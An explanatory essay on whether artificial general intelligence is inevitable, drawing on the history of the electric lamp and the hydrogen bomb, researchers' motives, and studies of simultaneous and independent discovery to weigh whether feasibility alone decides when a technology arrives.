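# Whether AI gets built because it can be, and what decides when a technology arrives

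## What "possible" and "inevitable" mean in the claim about AI

Technological determinism is the family of views that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. One version is common among the people who build artificial intelligence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told the New York Times in 2019, "Technology happens because it is possible." In a Guardian essay against this idea, *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025), the journalist Garrison Lovely notes that Altman was knowingly paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bomb.

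If Altman is right that possibility alone brings a technology about, a researcher who refuses to work on AI will simply be replaced, and a government that forbids the work will only move it to another country. There would be little point in arguing about whether to build AI, only about how to prepare for it. If he is wrong, or right only on a scale of centuries, refusals and laws may change a lot.

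The technology in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions vary. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) require only that it match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. A predicted date for AGI therefore means little without knowing which definition the forecaster used.

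### From possible to widely used

A technology is physically possible if it violates no law of nature. It is technically feasible once somebody could build a working example with the knowledge, materials and tools of the time, whatever the cost and whether or not anyone wants it. It is practical when it is good and cheap enough that someone would pay to use it. It becomes widely used later, if at all.

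The incandescent lamp went through these stages slowly enough that we can tell them apart. A current heats a thin conductor until it glows. Physics allowed this in ancient Rome, but it became feasible only with a steady supply of current. In the first years of the nineteenth century, Humphry Davy used a battery in London to make a strip of platinum glow. Others followed, and Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, cites a history of Thomas Edison's lamp that lists 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs. Their bulbs lit up, but most burned out too soon to be of much use for lighting a room. In 1879 Edison had a lamp that lasted, and in 1882 he opened a power station in New York to sell the current for it.

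Even then, most people still used gas and candles for light. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Brooks counts domestic electrification among the technologies that needed more than fifty years of deployment at scale before they reshaped the economy. He sees the same delay in AI. In 1987 he saw a talk that showed a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich. Nearly forty years later he could hail a driverless taxi in San Francisco, but the fleet is still tiny compared with the number of cars in the city. Brooks answers the objection that such delays are now getting shorter by pointing out that people thought so about each of his earlier examples too. That is a fair warning, but he chose the examples himself, so they may not be representative.

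The electric lamp therefore has at least three defensible arrival dates, spread over more than a century. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of invention, would reject the earliest. In Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* he argues that a device that only demonstrates a concept is a prototype, and that an invention has to solve the whole problem. He counts how long the world "waited" for an invention only from the point when it both was technically possible and had a market. He cites Korea's movable-type printing press, which predated Gutenberg's, as an example of an invention that goes nowhere for lack of a market.

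This rule makes sense for a historian of useful things, but it suits a dangerous technology less well. The atomic bomb mattered as soon as the first one worked, with no need for customers. People who fear AGI mostly fear the first working example, while people who expect it to transform the economy are usually talking about wide use, so the two groups can give dates for its arrival that are decades apart without disagreeing.

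There is also some dispute about whether AGI passes even the earliest test, physical possibility. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* describes exploratory engineering, the practice of arguing from physics that a technology is possible long before anyone can build it. It gives the example of a study by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who took a 1980s design for a self-copying space probe and a procedure for taking planets apart, and worked through the physics to argue that humanity could begin to colonise the reachable universe within decades. Applied to AI, the argument is that the brain is a physical object that evolution built without planning, and that what is known about the limits of computation suggests engineers could do better. Fisher and Severini contrast this with the view of the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn that intelligence may depend on features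 of biology that no machine can have. The argument from the brain looks stronger, but it establishes only that AGI is physically possible, as the lamp already was in Roman times.

The meaning of Altman's sentence depends on what he meant by "possible". If he meant physically possible, the sentence gives no date, and it would have been just as true of the lamp two thousand years ago. If he meant technically feasible, he was making the bold claim that people will build whatever they could build. The lamp fits that claim 23 times over, but it is a biased sample, because history books record few of the things that people could have made and never did. If he meant practical, he was saying that people make what other people will pay for, in which case demand explains most of what gets built and possibility explains little.

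### Three claims inside "inevitable"

Someone who calls AGI inevitable may mean that it will happen eventually, by a stated date, or no matter what anyone does. Speakers switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the others.

A claim that AI is inevitable is very hard to prove wrong if it has no date. In the blog post *On Inevitability* (August 2026), Borretti points out that "inevitable" on its own covers the entire future of humanity, in which almost anything will happen, including human extinction. He proposes replacing it with "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. A believer would then have to say, for example, that "AGI is 5-inevitable" or that artificial superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, is 10-inevitable, and either claim could turn out to be false. The historian Henry Adams made a dated prediction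 in 1909. Fisher and Severini recount that he extended a law of acceleration based on the growth of coal output and predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Technology advanced quickly in 2025, but not at an infinite rate, so his prediction failed.

Borretti uses the device mainly to expose a bad inference. Humans may not be the dominant intelligence in the universe a million years from now, but it does not follow that anyone should build superintelligence today, just as the certainty of dying someday is not a reason to die this afternoon. A person can fully accept that superintelligence will arrive eventually and still want to wait, because "eventually" could mean long after everyone now alive is dead.

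A company needs another premise to justify building now, and Lovely reports the one that circulates in AI laboratories: if we don't, someone else will, and less responsibly. The strength of this argument depends on how much later the next group would finish. Suppose a company would finish in year *t*, and that if it stopped, the next group would finish in year *t* + *d*. Stopping then delays AGI by *d* years. If *d* is six months, the company can argue with some justification that it would give up its influence over the result for almost no gain. If *d* is twenty years, stopping gives people a generation to study AGI and legislate for it. "AGI will come eventually" is true for any finite *d*, so choosing between the two cases requires an estimate of *d*. Lovely makes the same point when he writes that it really matters whether AGI comes in five, 20 or 100 years.

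*d* also depends on who stops. If one company among several close rivals refuses to build AGI, it may delay AGI by only months, while a rule that bound all of them might delay it much longer. That leads to the strongest of the three claims, that AGI will come whatever anyone does.

A useful definition from the philosophy of history is that an outcome is inevitable to the extent that different starting conditions would still lead to it, and contingent to the extent that it depends on them. Kinzel takes this definition from Yemima Ben-Menahem in *State of the field*, a survey of the debate over whether the results of science had to come out as they did. Several of the philosophers in the survey treat inevitability as a matter of degree. Ian Hacking scored himself a 2 on a scale from 1, strongly inevitabilist, to 5. Joseph Martin objected that a single scale is inadequate, because one has to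 say which feature of the outcome is contingent, and on what.

The history of the lamp supports Martin's claim. Without Edison there would still have been electric light, because Joseph Swan and Hiram Maxim developed bulbs independently of him. Kelly concludes that the incandescent bulb was inevitable in roughly the era when it appeared, though its particular form, say a tungsten coil in an oval bulb, was not. The economic historian Mokyr (2001), in *King Kong and Cold Fusion*, thinks the right question is whether other cultures would eventually have made the lamp if the West had never discovered electricity, not what would have happened without Edison. His answer is basically no, though he admits that he cannot specify the paths history would have taken instead, and there is no way to check. Still, he and Kelly can both be right. The lamp did not depend on any one inventor but, if Mokyr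 is correct, it depended heavily on the knowledge the inventors all shared.

A researcher who resigns from an AI company is in Edison's position, and Kelly's list of 23 is decent evidence that such a person is replaceable. But a law against building AI would take away the money or the permission while leaving the knowledge in place. Neither Kelly's list nor Mokyr's thought experiment tests the effect of such a law, because no government was trying to stop the electric lamp.

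A confident forecast can depend on what people will choose, so it need not be a claim of this strongest kind. A forecaster may put the chance of AGI within ten years at 95 per cent because she expects that nobody will try hard to prevent it. Similarly, shops will almost certainly be busy in the week before Christmas, though a government could close them. Borretti's "5-inevitable" could mean almost sure to happen within five years as things are going, or sure to happen within five years against all opposition. He mostly argues against the second claim, on the ground that very few companies can push the frontier forward. Fisher and Severini instead divide believers into a "strong" camp, who think the transformation is bound to come, and a "weak" camp, who think it is only likely. They put the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the weak camp. Even when someone in the weak camp gives a high probability,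 readers cannot tell from it how much depends on nobody interfering.

### Why anyone builds a thing, and why it came when it did

People have always wanted light after dark, which largely explains why so many of them tried to make an electric lamp. But the wish was just as strong in 1829 as in 1879, so it can't explain why a good lamp appeared in 1879. To explain when a technology arrives, one has to find something that changed. In the decades before Edison's lamp, better vacuum pumps made it possible to remove the air that would otherwise burn up the filament, and better generators made current cheap.

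The same test applies to explanations of AI. If scientists cannot resist a problem they are able to solve, that was presumably true in 1950 too. Curiosity can therefore explain why people work on AI in every decade, but not why any particular system came in the 2020s. Whatever made the problem soluble has to explain the timing. The wish for profit is about as constant as curiosity, but rivalry varies more because wars and races begin and end. A rivalry that began shortly before a technology appeared might well have set its date. Crawford's model includes four factors that also vary from one period to another. He thinks that once both of his gates are open, the length of the delay depends on how much research effort there is, how quickly researchers can communicate, how large the market looks and whether some taboo keeps people away.

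This is why a person can be a determinist about what gets invented but not about when. Mechanize, a company that says it wants to automate the whole economy, wrote that innovation is usually pictured as a series of choices about "what to invent, how to invent it, and when". Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes the passage to attack the company's fatalism. Some of these things could be inevitable even if others are not. Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, suspects that a different history would have changed the timing, order and details of inventions but still produced broadly similar kinds of technology, according to the summary in Progress Forum's *Are Technologies Inevitable?*. If Clancy is right, the eventual arrival of AGI could be inevitable even if its arrival by 2030 depended on accidents.

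There are four main positions on why a technology like AI gets built. The first is that researchers build what they can because a "technically sweet" problem, in Oppenheimer's phrase, draws them in before they ask what the result is for. The second, which Kelly holds, is that once the supporting knowledge and components exist, one inventor or another will take the next step. The third is that rivalry and money are mainly responsible. Fisher and Severini relate that the computer scientist Vernor Vinge was already arguing in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to create superintelligent machines, because there was so much to gain. The fourth is that people and institutions choose among the technologies open to them. Lovely takes this position, as does the essay Keep the Future Human, which calls the inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate".

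## The view that researchers will build AI because they can

Geoffrey Hinton spent decades developing the neural networks that today's AI is built on. At a Royal Society meeting in London, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he did not expect AI to be achieved before 2070, and that he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports the exchange and reads the word "sweet" as an echo of Oppenheimer.

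This is the strongest form of the view, because Hinton expected the research to do harm and carried on. If many able researchers are like him, warning them about AI will do little to stop them, because they already believe the warnings.

Altman's claim goes further, because it is about what will happen and not only what researchers want. He made it at a dinner in 2019, which Metz (2023) describes in *The ChatGPT King Isn’t Worried, but He Knows You Might Be*, a New York Times profile that NZ Herald (2023) reprinted. Microsoft had agreed a few days earlier to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and at the dinner Altman compared his company to the Manhattan Project. Altman is not a researcher or an engineer, and in 2023 he said that he held no stake in OpenAI and drew a salary of about $65,000. His mentor Paul Graham suggested that he ran the company anyway because he probably had enough money already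 and he likes power. So the best-known recent statement of the view comes from someone who apparently was not motivated by the pleasure of solving the problem himself.

By the time Hinton left Google in 2023, he had stopped using Oppenheimer's line. The New York Times reported that he used to paraphrase it when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. Part of him now regretted his life's work, and he consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. This excuse claims that his doing the work made no difference, whereas the sweetness of the problem explains why he did it. He had also stopped believing that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Perhaps sweetness was an easier reason to give when the danger seemed decades away.

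### The hydrogen bomb

Oppenheimer made his remark about the hydrogen bomb while defending himself at a 1954 hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. The hearing was held by a board of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, and one of the charges was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and slowed it down. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reproduces much of the testimony. Oppenheimer was trying to explain why he had advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 but had come to feel differently by 1951. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he told the board, adding that you argue about what to do with it only after it works. He said the same had been true of the atomic bomb.

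An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, and a hydrogen bomb uses the heat and pressure of an atomic bomb to fuse light ones. Physicists called the hydrogen bomb the Super. Oppenheimer and his colleagues were already enthusiastic about the idea in the summer of 1942, but Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, did little work on it during the war and reached no firm conclusions.

In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. The following month the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against it, with one member absent. The committee nevertheless thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five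 years. Six members, including Oppenheimer, added that the bomb "should never be produced" and might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it evil in any light and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought a test that broke the pledge could very probably be detected.

Fermi is a particularly awkward case for the view. Oppenheimer testified that Fermi had always been interested in the Super, and had probably realised very early that a fission bomb might get hot enough to ignite lighter elements. Yet Fermi wanted his government to renounce the Super.

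Oppenheimer told the board that the committee's objection to the bomb was that "we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made". He reconciled this with his remark about technical sweetness by distinguishing a project that might work from one that was beautiful. He said the 1949 programme was "a tortured thing" and one could argue against wanting it even if one could have it, but nobody could argue that way about the technical side of the 1951 programme.

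The earlier design used an atomic bomb to start fusion in a small amount of fuel, in the hope that it would spread down a long tube. It would almost certainly have needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors could make only by producing less plutonium. Gordon Dean, who became chairman of the Commission in 1950, testified that building one such weapon might have meant giving up 20 to 80 plutonium bombs, and that it might then have failed. In February 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed compressing the fuel first, and the physicist Edward Teller saw that radiation from the atomic bomb could do the compressing. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026), they described this design in a report on 9 March 1951, and a test in the Pacific on 1 November 1952, less than twenty months later, showed that it worked.

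The United States had decided to go ahead long before then. On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked to advise him. One of them, the Commission's chairman David Lilienthal, opposed the bomb. "What the hell are we waiting for?" Truman asked, according to Oxford University Press. Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes. In a letter to Lilienthal that day, Truman directed the Commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, according to the summary in NonProArchive's *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). So he ordered the work without knowing whether it could succeed. According to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort in early March.

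In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman cited his responsibility as commander in chief to defend the country against any possible aggressor. His reasons had nothing to do with the beauty of the physics. In private he complained that the military establishment was "blitzing" him into the decision, though History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that he had little real doubt about what he would decide.

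The sweet design therefore cannot explain why the United States set out to build the bomb. It might still explain why scientists stopped objecting, but Oppenheimer's testimony casts doubt on that too. He said that after October 1949 the committee's reports on the Super no longer mentioned the moral and political issues or questioned the basic decision. If he remembered correctly, the advisers stopped objecting about a year before the design became attractive. The president's order explains this more simply than the physics does. Oppenheimer also had a motive for stressing the change of design, since the Commission's lawyer was insinuating that he had opposed the bomb out of sympathy for the Soviet Union.

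The new design had a large effect on the date. Oppenheimer guessed that if the United States had had good ideas in 1945 and wanted to use them, it might have had a hydrogen bomb by 1947 or 1948. He thought it would still not have had one in 1954 without the ideas of 1951. Another witness in Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* said that more people could not have made more progress between January 1950 and early 1951, and that nobody can plan a discovery like Teller's.

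Teller himself thought people mattered more. In testimony printed in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, he said that mere "moral support" from people like Oppenheimer at the end of the war could have kept at least as many scientists at Los Alamos as the laboratory struggled to recruit in 1949. Teller had wanted the bomb all along and had a grievance, so he was not a neutral witness. But both he and the other witness could be right, because Teller was talking about the late 1940s, when few people were looking for a better design, and the other witness was talking about a year when many were. If Teller was right, the reluctance of one admired physicist helped to delay a weapon that other physicists were eager to build.

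### From a motive to a prediction

Hinton and Oppenheimer described what tempts a researcher. It takes four premises to get from there to the conclusion that AI will be built:

1. AI is feasible.
2. Enough capable people want to build it for its own sake.
3. Those people can get the money, equipment and materials.
4. Nobody stops them.

Whether feasibility and desire are enough to get AI built depends on what the project costs. They are almost enough if one laboratory can pay for it out of its ordinary budget, because the researchers already have the means, and anyone trying to stop them would have to know what every laboratory was doing. Very few people need to feel the desire. Suppose 1,000 people in the world could do the work and ten of them cannot resist it. If the project needs only one person, it will happen even if the other 990 refuse.

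The early work on the Super was roughly of this kind. Oppenheimer testified that he had moral qualms about it as early as 1942, but worked on it anyway because it was "a work of exploration" and not the preparation of a weapon. When the Commission's lawyer asked whether he had meant to spend millions if not billions of dollars of public money for his own satisfaction, Oppenheimer replied that they had spent no such sums.

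A project that does cost billions needs a backer, who will have their own reasons for funding it. If it needs 300 of the 1,000 capable people, the ten enthusiasts are not enough, and someone has to pay or persuade another 290. The backer can also end the project by refusing to pay for it, without any law or inspection. At this scale, the researchers' desire to build AI still makes them easier to recruit, but most of the explanation has to come from the premises about money and permission.

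The Commission usually decided on new types of weapon itself, after consulting the Department of Defense. In 1949 it reported that it could not finally resolve whether to build the Super, in a document that appears in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, the adviser who missed the October meeting, had written to Oppenheimer beforehand that building the bomb in three to five years would surely take a greater effort than the Manhattan Project. He deplored the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back. He thought the committee had to consider whether the United States was in a race and perhaps already behind, and nothing in his letter suggests that he found the problem technically appealing.

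AI has also moved from research driven by curiosity to development funded by large companies. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students in Toronto built a neural network that learned to identify common objects in photographs, and Google bought their company for $44 million. By January 2023 Altman had signed a contract with Microsoft for another $10 billion. Hinton's curiosity explains the Toronto network well, but it is a poor explanation for Microsoft's investment.

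The argument from curiosity gets stronger again if costs fall. In twenty years, a university department may be able to build something that only a government or a giant company can build today, and by then a few determined people could be enough. This is much better evidence that AGI will come eventually than that it will come soon.

### Whether "can" means "ought"

An older tradition puts less weight on individual temptation. Writers on technology use "technological imperative" to mean that whatever can be done will be done, and they often credit the physicist Dennis Gabor with the bluntest version of the idea. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society*, first published in 1954, that modern societies seek the most efficient method in every area of life, and that this search was no longer under anyone's control. On his account, the systems researchers worked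 in would push them the same way whether or not they enjoyed their work.

Hasan Ozbekhan, a planner writing in the late 1960s, used the phrase "can implies ought" to criticize what he saw as a growing habit of treating feasibility as a reason to act. Oppenheimer's testimony shows the same habit. He said that once he saw how to make the hydrogen bomb, it was clear to him that "one had to at least make the thing". The physics showed only that the bomb could be made, so his belief that it had to be made came from something else, perhaps fear that the Soviet Union would make one, or his sense of what a scientist does.

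If Ellul is right, a change of heart among scientists will achieve very little, but if Ozbekhan is right, the imperative is a custom, which can have exceptions and can weaken. The October 1949 advice against building the Super looks like such an exception. The advisers included several leaders of the atomic bomb project, and they thought the Super would probably work. But the government overruled them within a few months, so the episode is better evidence that scientists will advise against a weapon they think is feasible than that they can prevent it.

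### What researchers will give up

In a study published in 2004, the economist Scott Stern tested whether scientists will give up salary to do research, which is a more reliable sign of their motives than what they say. If they value research for its own sake, they should accept lower pay from an employer that lets them pursue and publish their own work. Comparing salaries across scientists can hide this, because the best ones tend to get both more money and more freedom. Stern therefore surveyed biologists who had received several job offers at the end of their postdoctoral training, and compared the offers made to the same person. Offers from employers that allowed this freedom came with roughly a quarter less pay.

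That is a substantial sum, and it is good evidence that the motive is real. It does not show that curiosity is the only motive. Publishing also builds a reputation, which can later help a scientist get a better job, so part of the quarter of salary given up may be an investment. The sample was small and consisted of biologists. The result also implies that a richer employer can outbid the scientists' preference by offering enough extra salary.

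In a 2010 study, Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann surveyed several hundred doctoral students in science and engineering. Students who wanted to work in industry had a weaker "taste for science" than those who wanted academic careers, and cared more about salary and access to resources. Their interest in resources makes it harder to infer AI researchers' motives from where they work. The New Yorker reported that in 2015 industry was hiring people with doctorates so fast that some in the field worried about a shortage of talent in universities. Some of those hired no doubt went for the money. Others may have gone because companies had the computers, and they could be as curious as the researchers who stayed in universities.

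Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944 because he feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first. He left late that year, after learning that the Germans had abandoned the attempt. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. Oppenheimer estimated that a thousand or more scientists worked at Los Alamos. He told the board at his 1954 security hearing that he did not think they had ever worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered.

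Rotblat later wrote that the reason he heard most often from colleagues who stayed was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Oppenheimer told the board almost the same thing when he spoke of technical sweetness. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some were afraid for their careers. Oppenheimer also gave a more dutiful explanation for the pace, saying they wanted the bomb ready in case it was needed before the war ended.

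Rotblat was recalling conversations from forty years earlier, but his account is probably the best evidence that curiosity can keep people at work after their original reason has gone. The scientists he described were already living at Los Alamos, though, on a project the army was paying for, and they had to make a decision only if they wanted to leave. Their example is weaker evidence that curiosity would have brought them there without the war.

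### Curiosity and the date

The main objection to the view is still that researchers' curiosity is constant, so it cannot explain why a technology arrives when it does. Hinton's career supports this. He took up neural networks as a graduate student in 1972, when few researchers believed in them, but the network in Toronto appeared only in 2012. His curiosity did not help him forecast AI either. In the same conversation in which he called the prospect of discovery too sweet, he said AI would not arrive before 2070, and within eight years he no longer believed it was that far away.

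A defender can answer that a problem can become sweeter even if researchers' curiosity may be constant. Physicists were curious about the Super from 1942 on, but it became sweet only in 1951, when Ulam and Teller found a way to build it. Work then went so quickly that Oppenheimer said he was amazed. Researchers in other fields may also leave many different questions to work on one hard problem when it suddenly looks soluble. This reasonably explains why progress speeds up after a breakthrough, but not when the breakthrough happens. Work on the Super also had a presidential order behind it.

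A better reply is that curiosity keeps researchers working on a subject until the means arrive. A working system can't appear until researchers have both the necessary ideas and good enough hardware. Curiosity can bring the ideas sooner, but it does much less to speed up the hardware, which depends on what chip makers can sell. The ideas came first in deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, but for decades limited hardware kept researchers from getting it to work well. From about 2010, large collections of data and cheap video-game processors made a dramatic difference, without any profound theoretical breakthrough.

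The ideas behind deep learning were already there when fast processors arrived because people like Hinton had kept working through years when neural networks were out of favour. An investor who wanted a return in five years would have had good reason to quit. If everyone had quit, the processors would still have arrived, since people were buying them to play games, but deep learning would have been delayed by however long it took someone to work out the ideas. Curiosity could not have produced the results of 2012 thirty years earlier, but it may well have kept them from coming ten years later. Discouraging researchers would therefore have delayed AI most during the decades when very few people worked on neural networks and hardly anyone saw a reason to stop them.

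## The view that inventions come once their prerequisites exist

If Hinton's excuse, that somebody else would have done the work, is true of inventors in general, their curiosity hardly matters. On this view, once the knowledge, materials and components an invention needs all exist, someone will put them together, whether out of curiosity, for money or on military orders.

On this view, an invention becomes feasible when the last of its prerequisites arrives, and it appears soon afterwards. This can explain why an invention arrives when it does, which curiosity cannot. Hardly anyone disputes that inventions have prerequisites, but these set only the earliest possible date. The view holds only if someone makes the invention soon after it becomes feasible, and most of the dispute is about whether that happens.

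### From the electric railway to every possible technology

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Sociologists call these multiples, and discoveries made by only one person singletons. Ogburn and Thomas wrote, in a remark quoted by the website Heleo, that further research could extend the list considerably. They reasoned that the supply of talent changes little between generations, whereas knowledge and tools change a great deal, so knowledge and tools must explain when inventions come. In a passage that Kelly quotes, they asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" At least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway.

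Ogburn (1923), in *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, compared the growth of the stock of inventions to compound interest. Each invention becomes an ingredient for later ones, so a society that already has many will produce new ones faster. He expected growth to come in jumps and thought vested interests, among other things, could hold it back.

In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiples are the normal case and that singletons need explaining. Part of his evidence was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his discoveries unpublished. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that other people later made the same discoveries without knowing of his. Merton also pointed out that scientists race anxiously to publish, which makes sense only if they expect someone else to make the same discovery soon. In his view most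 singletons would have become multiples if the other researchers hadn't given up when they heard the news. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts the race to publish among Merton's more plausible arguments. Merton (1963) also noted that the idea of multiple discovery was itself a multiple, since historians, inventors, lawyers and Marxists, among others, had repeatedly pointed out multiples over a century and a half.

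In a 1967 essay, *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner tried to explain why inventions should follow a fixed order. He noted that inventors rarely leap far ahead. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. He thought inventions came in sequence because knowledge builds up gradually and because workshops must have the skill to make them. Knowing how steam expands is not enough to build a steam engine, which also needs a large iron cylinder that fits its piston closely. Heilbroner believed many scientists could foresee in general terms what technology would be able to do 25 or even 50 years ahead, but could not draw up a timetable of discoveries.

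Kelly's evidence for inevitability is of three kinds. He cites multiples, the order in which isolated continents invented things, and modern trends of improvement that are hard to stop or alter. He also argues that geniuses are not exceptions. The psychologist Dean Simonton found that the most prominent scientists took part in the most multiples, and Lord Kelvin was involved in 30. On this account, a genius makes many discoveries first, but other people were already working towards them. Kelly's hardest case is Einstein, whose biographer Walter Isaacson thought that someone else would have found relativity, but not for at least ten years. Kelly concludes that even Einstein was ahead of the inevitable by "maybe 10 years". This treats Isaacson's minimum as an estimate, and the gap could have been much longer.

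The broadest version of this view is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom accepts that this could be false, because some physically possible technology might be too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might keep doing research forever and still never develop it. The conjecture gives no date, but it implies that a ban on AGI alone would eventually fail, because research in general would continue.

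### Mechanize's argument and the missing wheel

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) set out the case for Mechanize, the company that wants to automate the economy. They claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now. They compare technological development to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that machines that replace workers entirely would be more useful than tools that assist them, and conclude that such machines are inevitable and the only real choice is whether to hasten them.

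The argument for this view starts from the fact that some inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the telescope, for example, before people learned to grind lenses. Such dependencies rule out some orders of invention but leave many others possible. As Drago replies, nothing about computers requires tools for attacking them to come before tools for defending them.

People who hold this view also point to simultaneous inventions. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the method still used to smelt aluminium, which is to dissolve its oxide in molten cryolite and pass an electric current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran their jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone,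 and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice of an invention still in progress, for a nearly identical design.

Barnett and his colleagues find the telephone the most striking of these examples, but it is weaker than aluminium. They put Bell's application fifth in that day's records and Gray's thirty-ninth, whereas Kelly says Gray arrived three hours before Bell. Kelly also reports that the two sides accused each other of espionage and plagiarism, so it is hard to be sure they worked independently. But he says at least three other tinkerers had made working telephones years earlier, so the invention probably did not depend on both Bell and Gray. Barnett and his colleagues think AI fits the pattern too, since they estimate that GPT-4 came two years after the computing power it needed. They treat human cloning and nuclear power as special cases.

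Barnett and his colleagues' last argument is that isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and his colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. This should be better evidence than two patents on the same day, because the Aztecs could not have learned these ideas from the Spanish.

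They include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations arrived at separately. Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica, the region of the Aztecs and the Maya, put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, and had no potter's wheels. They did have good roads, including a Maya causeway that runs almost straight for over sixty miles. Historians often say they had no carts because they had no animals to pull them, but Drago points out that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them only to carry loads on their backs. Kelly had conceded the gap in *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier version of his chapter, and took it as a sign that people in the Americas had made their other inventions without outside help.

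The toys show that their makers knew the principle of the wheel, so a defender of this view has to say that a useful cart also required something else, such as flatter country or stronger animals. That may be right, but if defenders can add a prerequisite whenever an invention fails to appear, no example could count against the view. Drago makes a similar complaint about Mechanize's account, under which, he says, any feasible technology that nobody developed must not have been important enough. The lack of carts is reasonable evidence against the claim that inventions come soon after they become possible, though not against the claim that they come eventually.

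Kelly tested convergence more systematically. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in Africa, in western Eurasia and in east Asia with Australia. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which they appeared in each region. On a scale where 1 means the same order everywhere, the three regions scored 0.93, and adding the Americas lowered the score to 0.85. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because people need thread before they can make textiles. But pottery also came before metalwork everywhere, and Kelly sees no reason why it had to, though people may have learned from kilns how to reach high temperatures.

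The scores are impressive, but the catalogue left out anything that failed to appear in all three regions, so it could reveal few cases like the wheel, where a region lacked an invention that others had. Only 22 of the 53 innovations appeared in the Americas. The scores also measure order and ignore delay, so a region could be thousands of years behind the others and still score 1.

### How often two people make the same discovery

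Ogburn, Thomas and Merton listed discoveries that more than one person made independently, but they did not count those made only once, so their lists cannot show how common independent discovery is. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews the attempts to measure that rate.

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 scientists and mathematicians whether anyone had ever beaten them to a result. About 63 per cent said yes, and 1.2 per cent said it had already happened with their current project. If respondents were on average halfway through their current projects, the chance of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5 per cent. At that rate, a scientist who takes on forty projects has about a 64 per cent chance of being beaten at least once, which is close to the 63 per cent who said they had been. Kelly cites the same survey as evidence that scientists regard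 being beaten as normal.

Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar rate in structural biology. Researchers who work out the shape of a protein submit it to a shared database, which usually keeps it confidential until they publish. The database therefore shows when two teams finished the same work without knowing about each other, which happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. In evolutionary medicine, Painter and his co-authors looked for new technical words that later papers adopted. In 5.6 per cent of cases, more than one paper introduced the word in the same year, but some of those papers had the same authors, so Clancy thinks 2 to 3 per cent is plausible here too.

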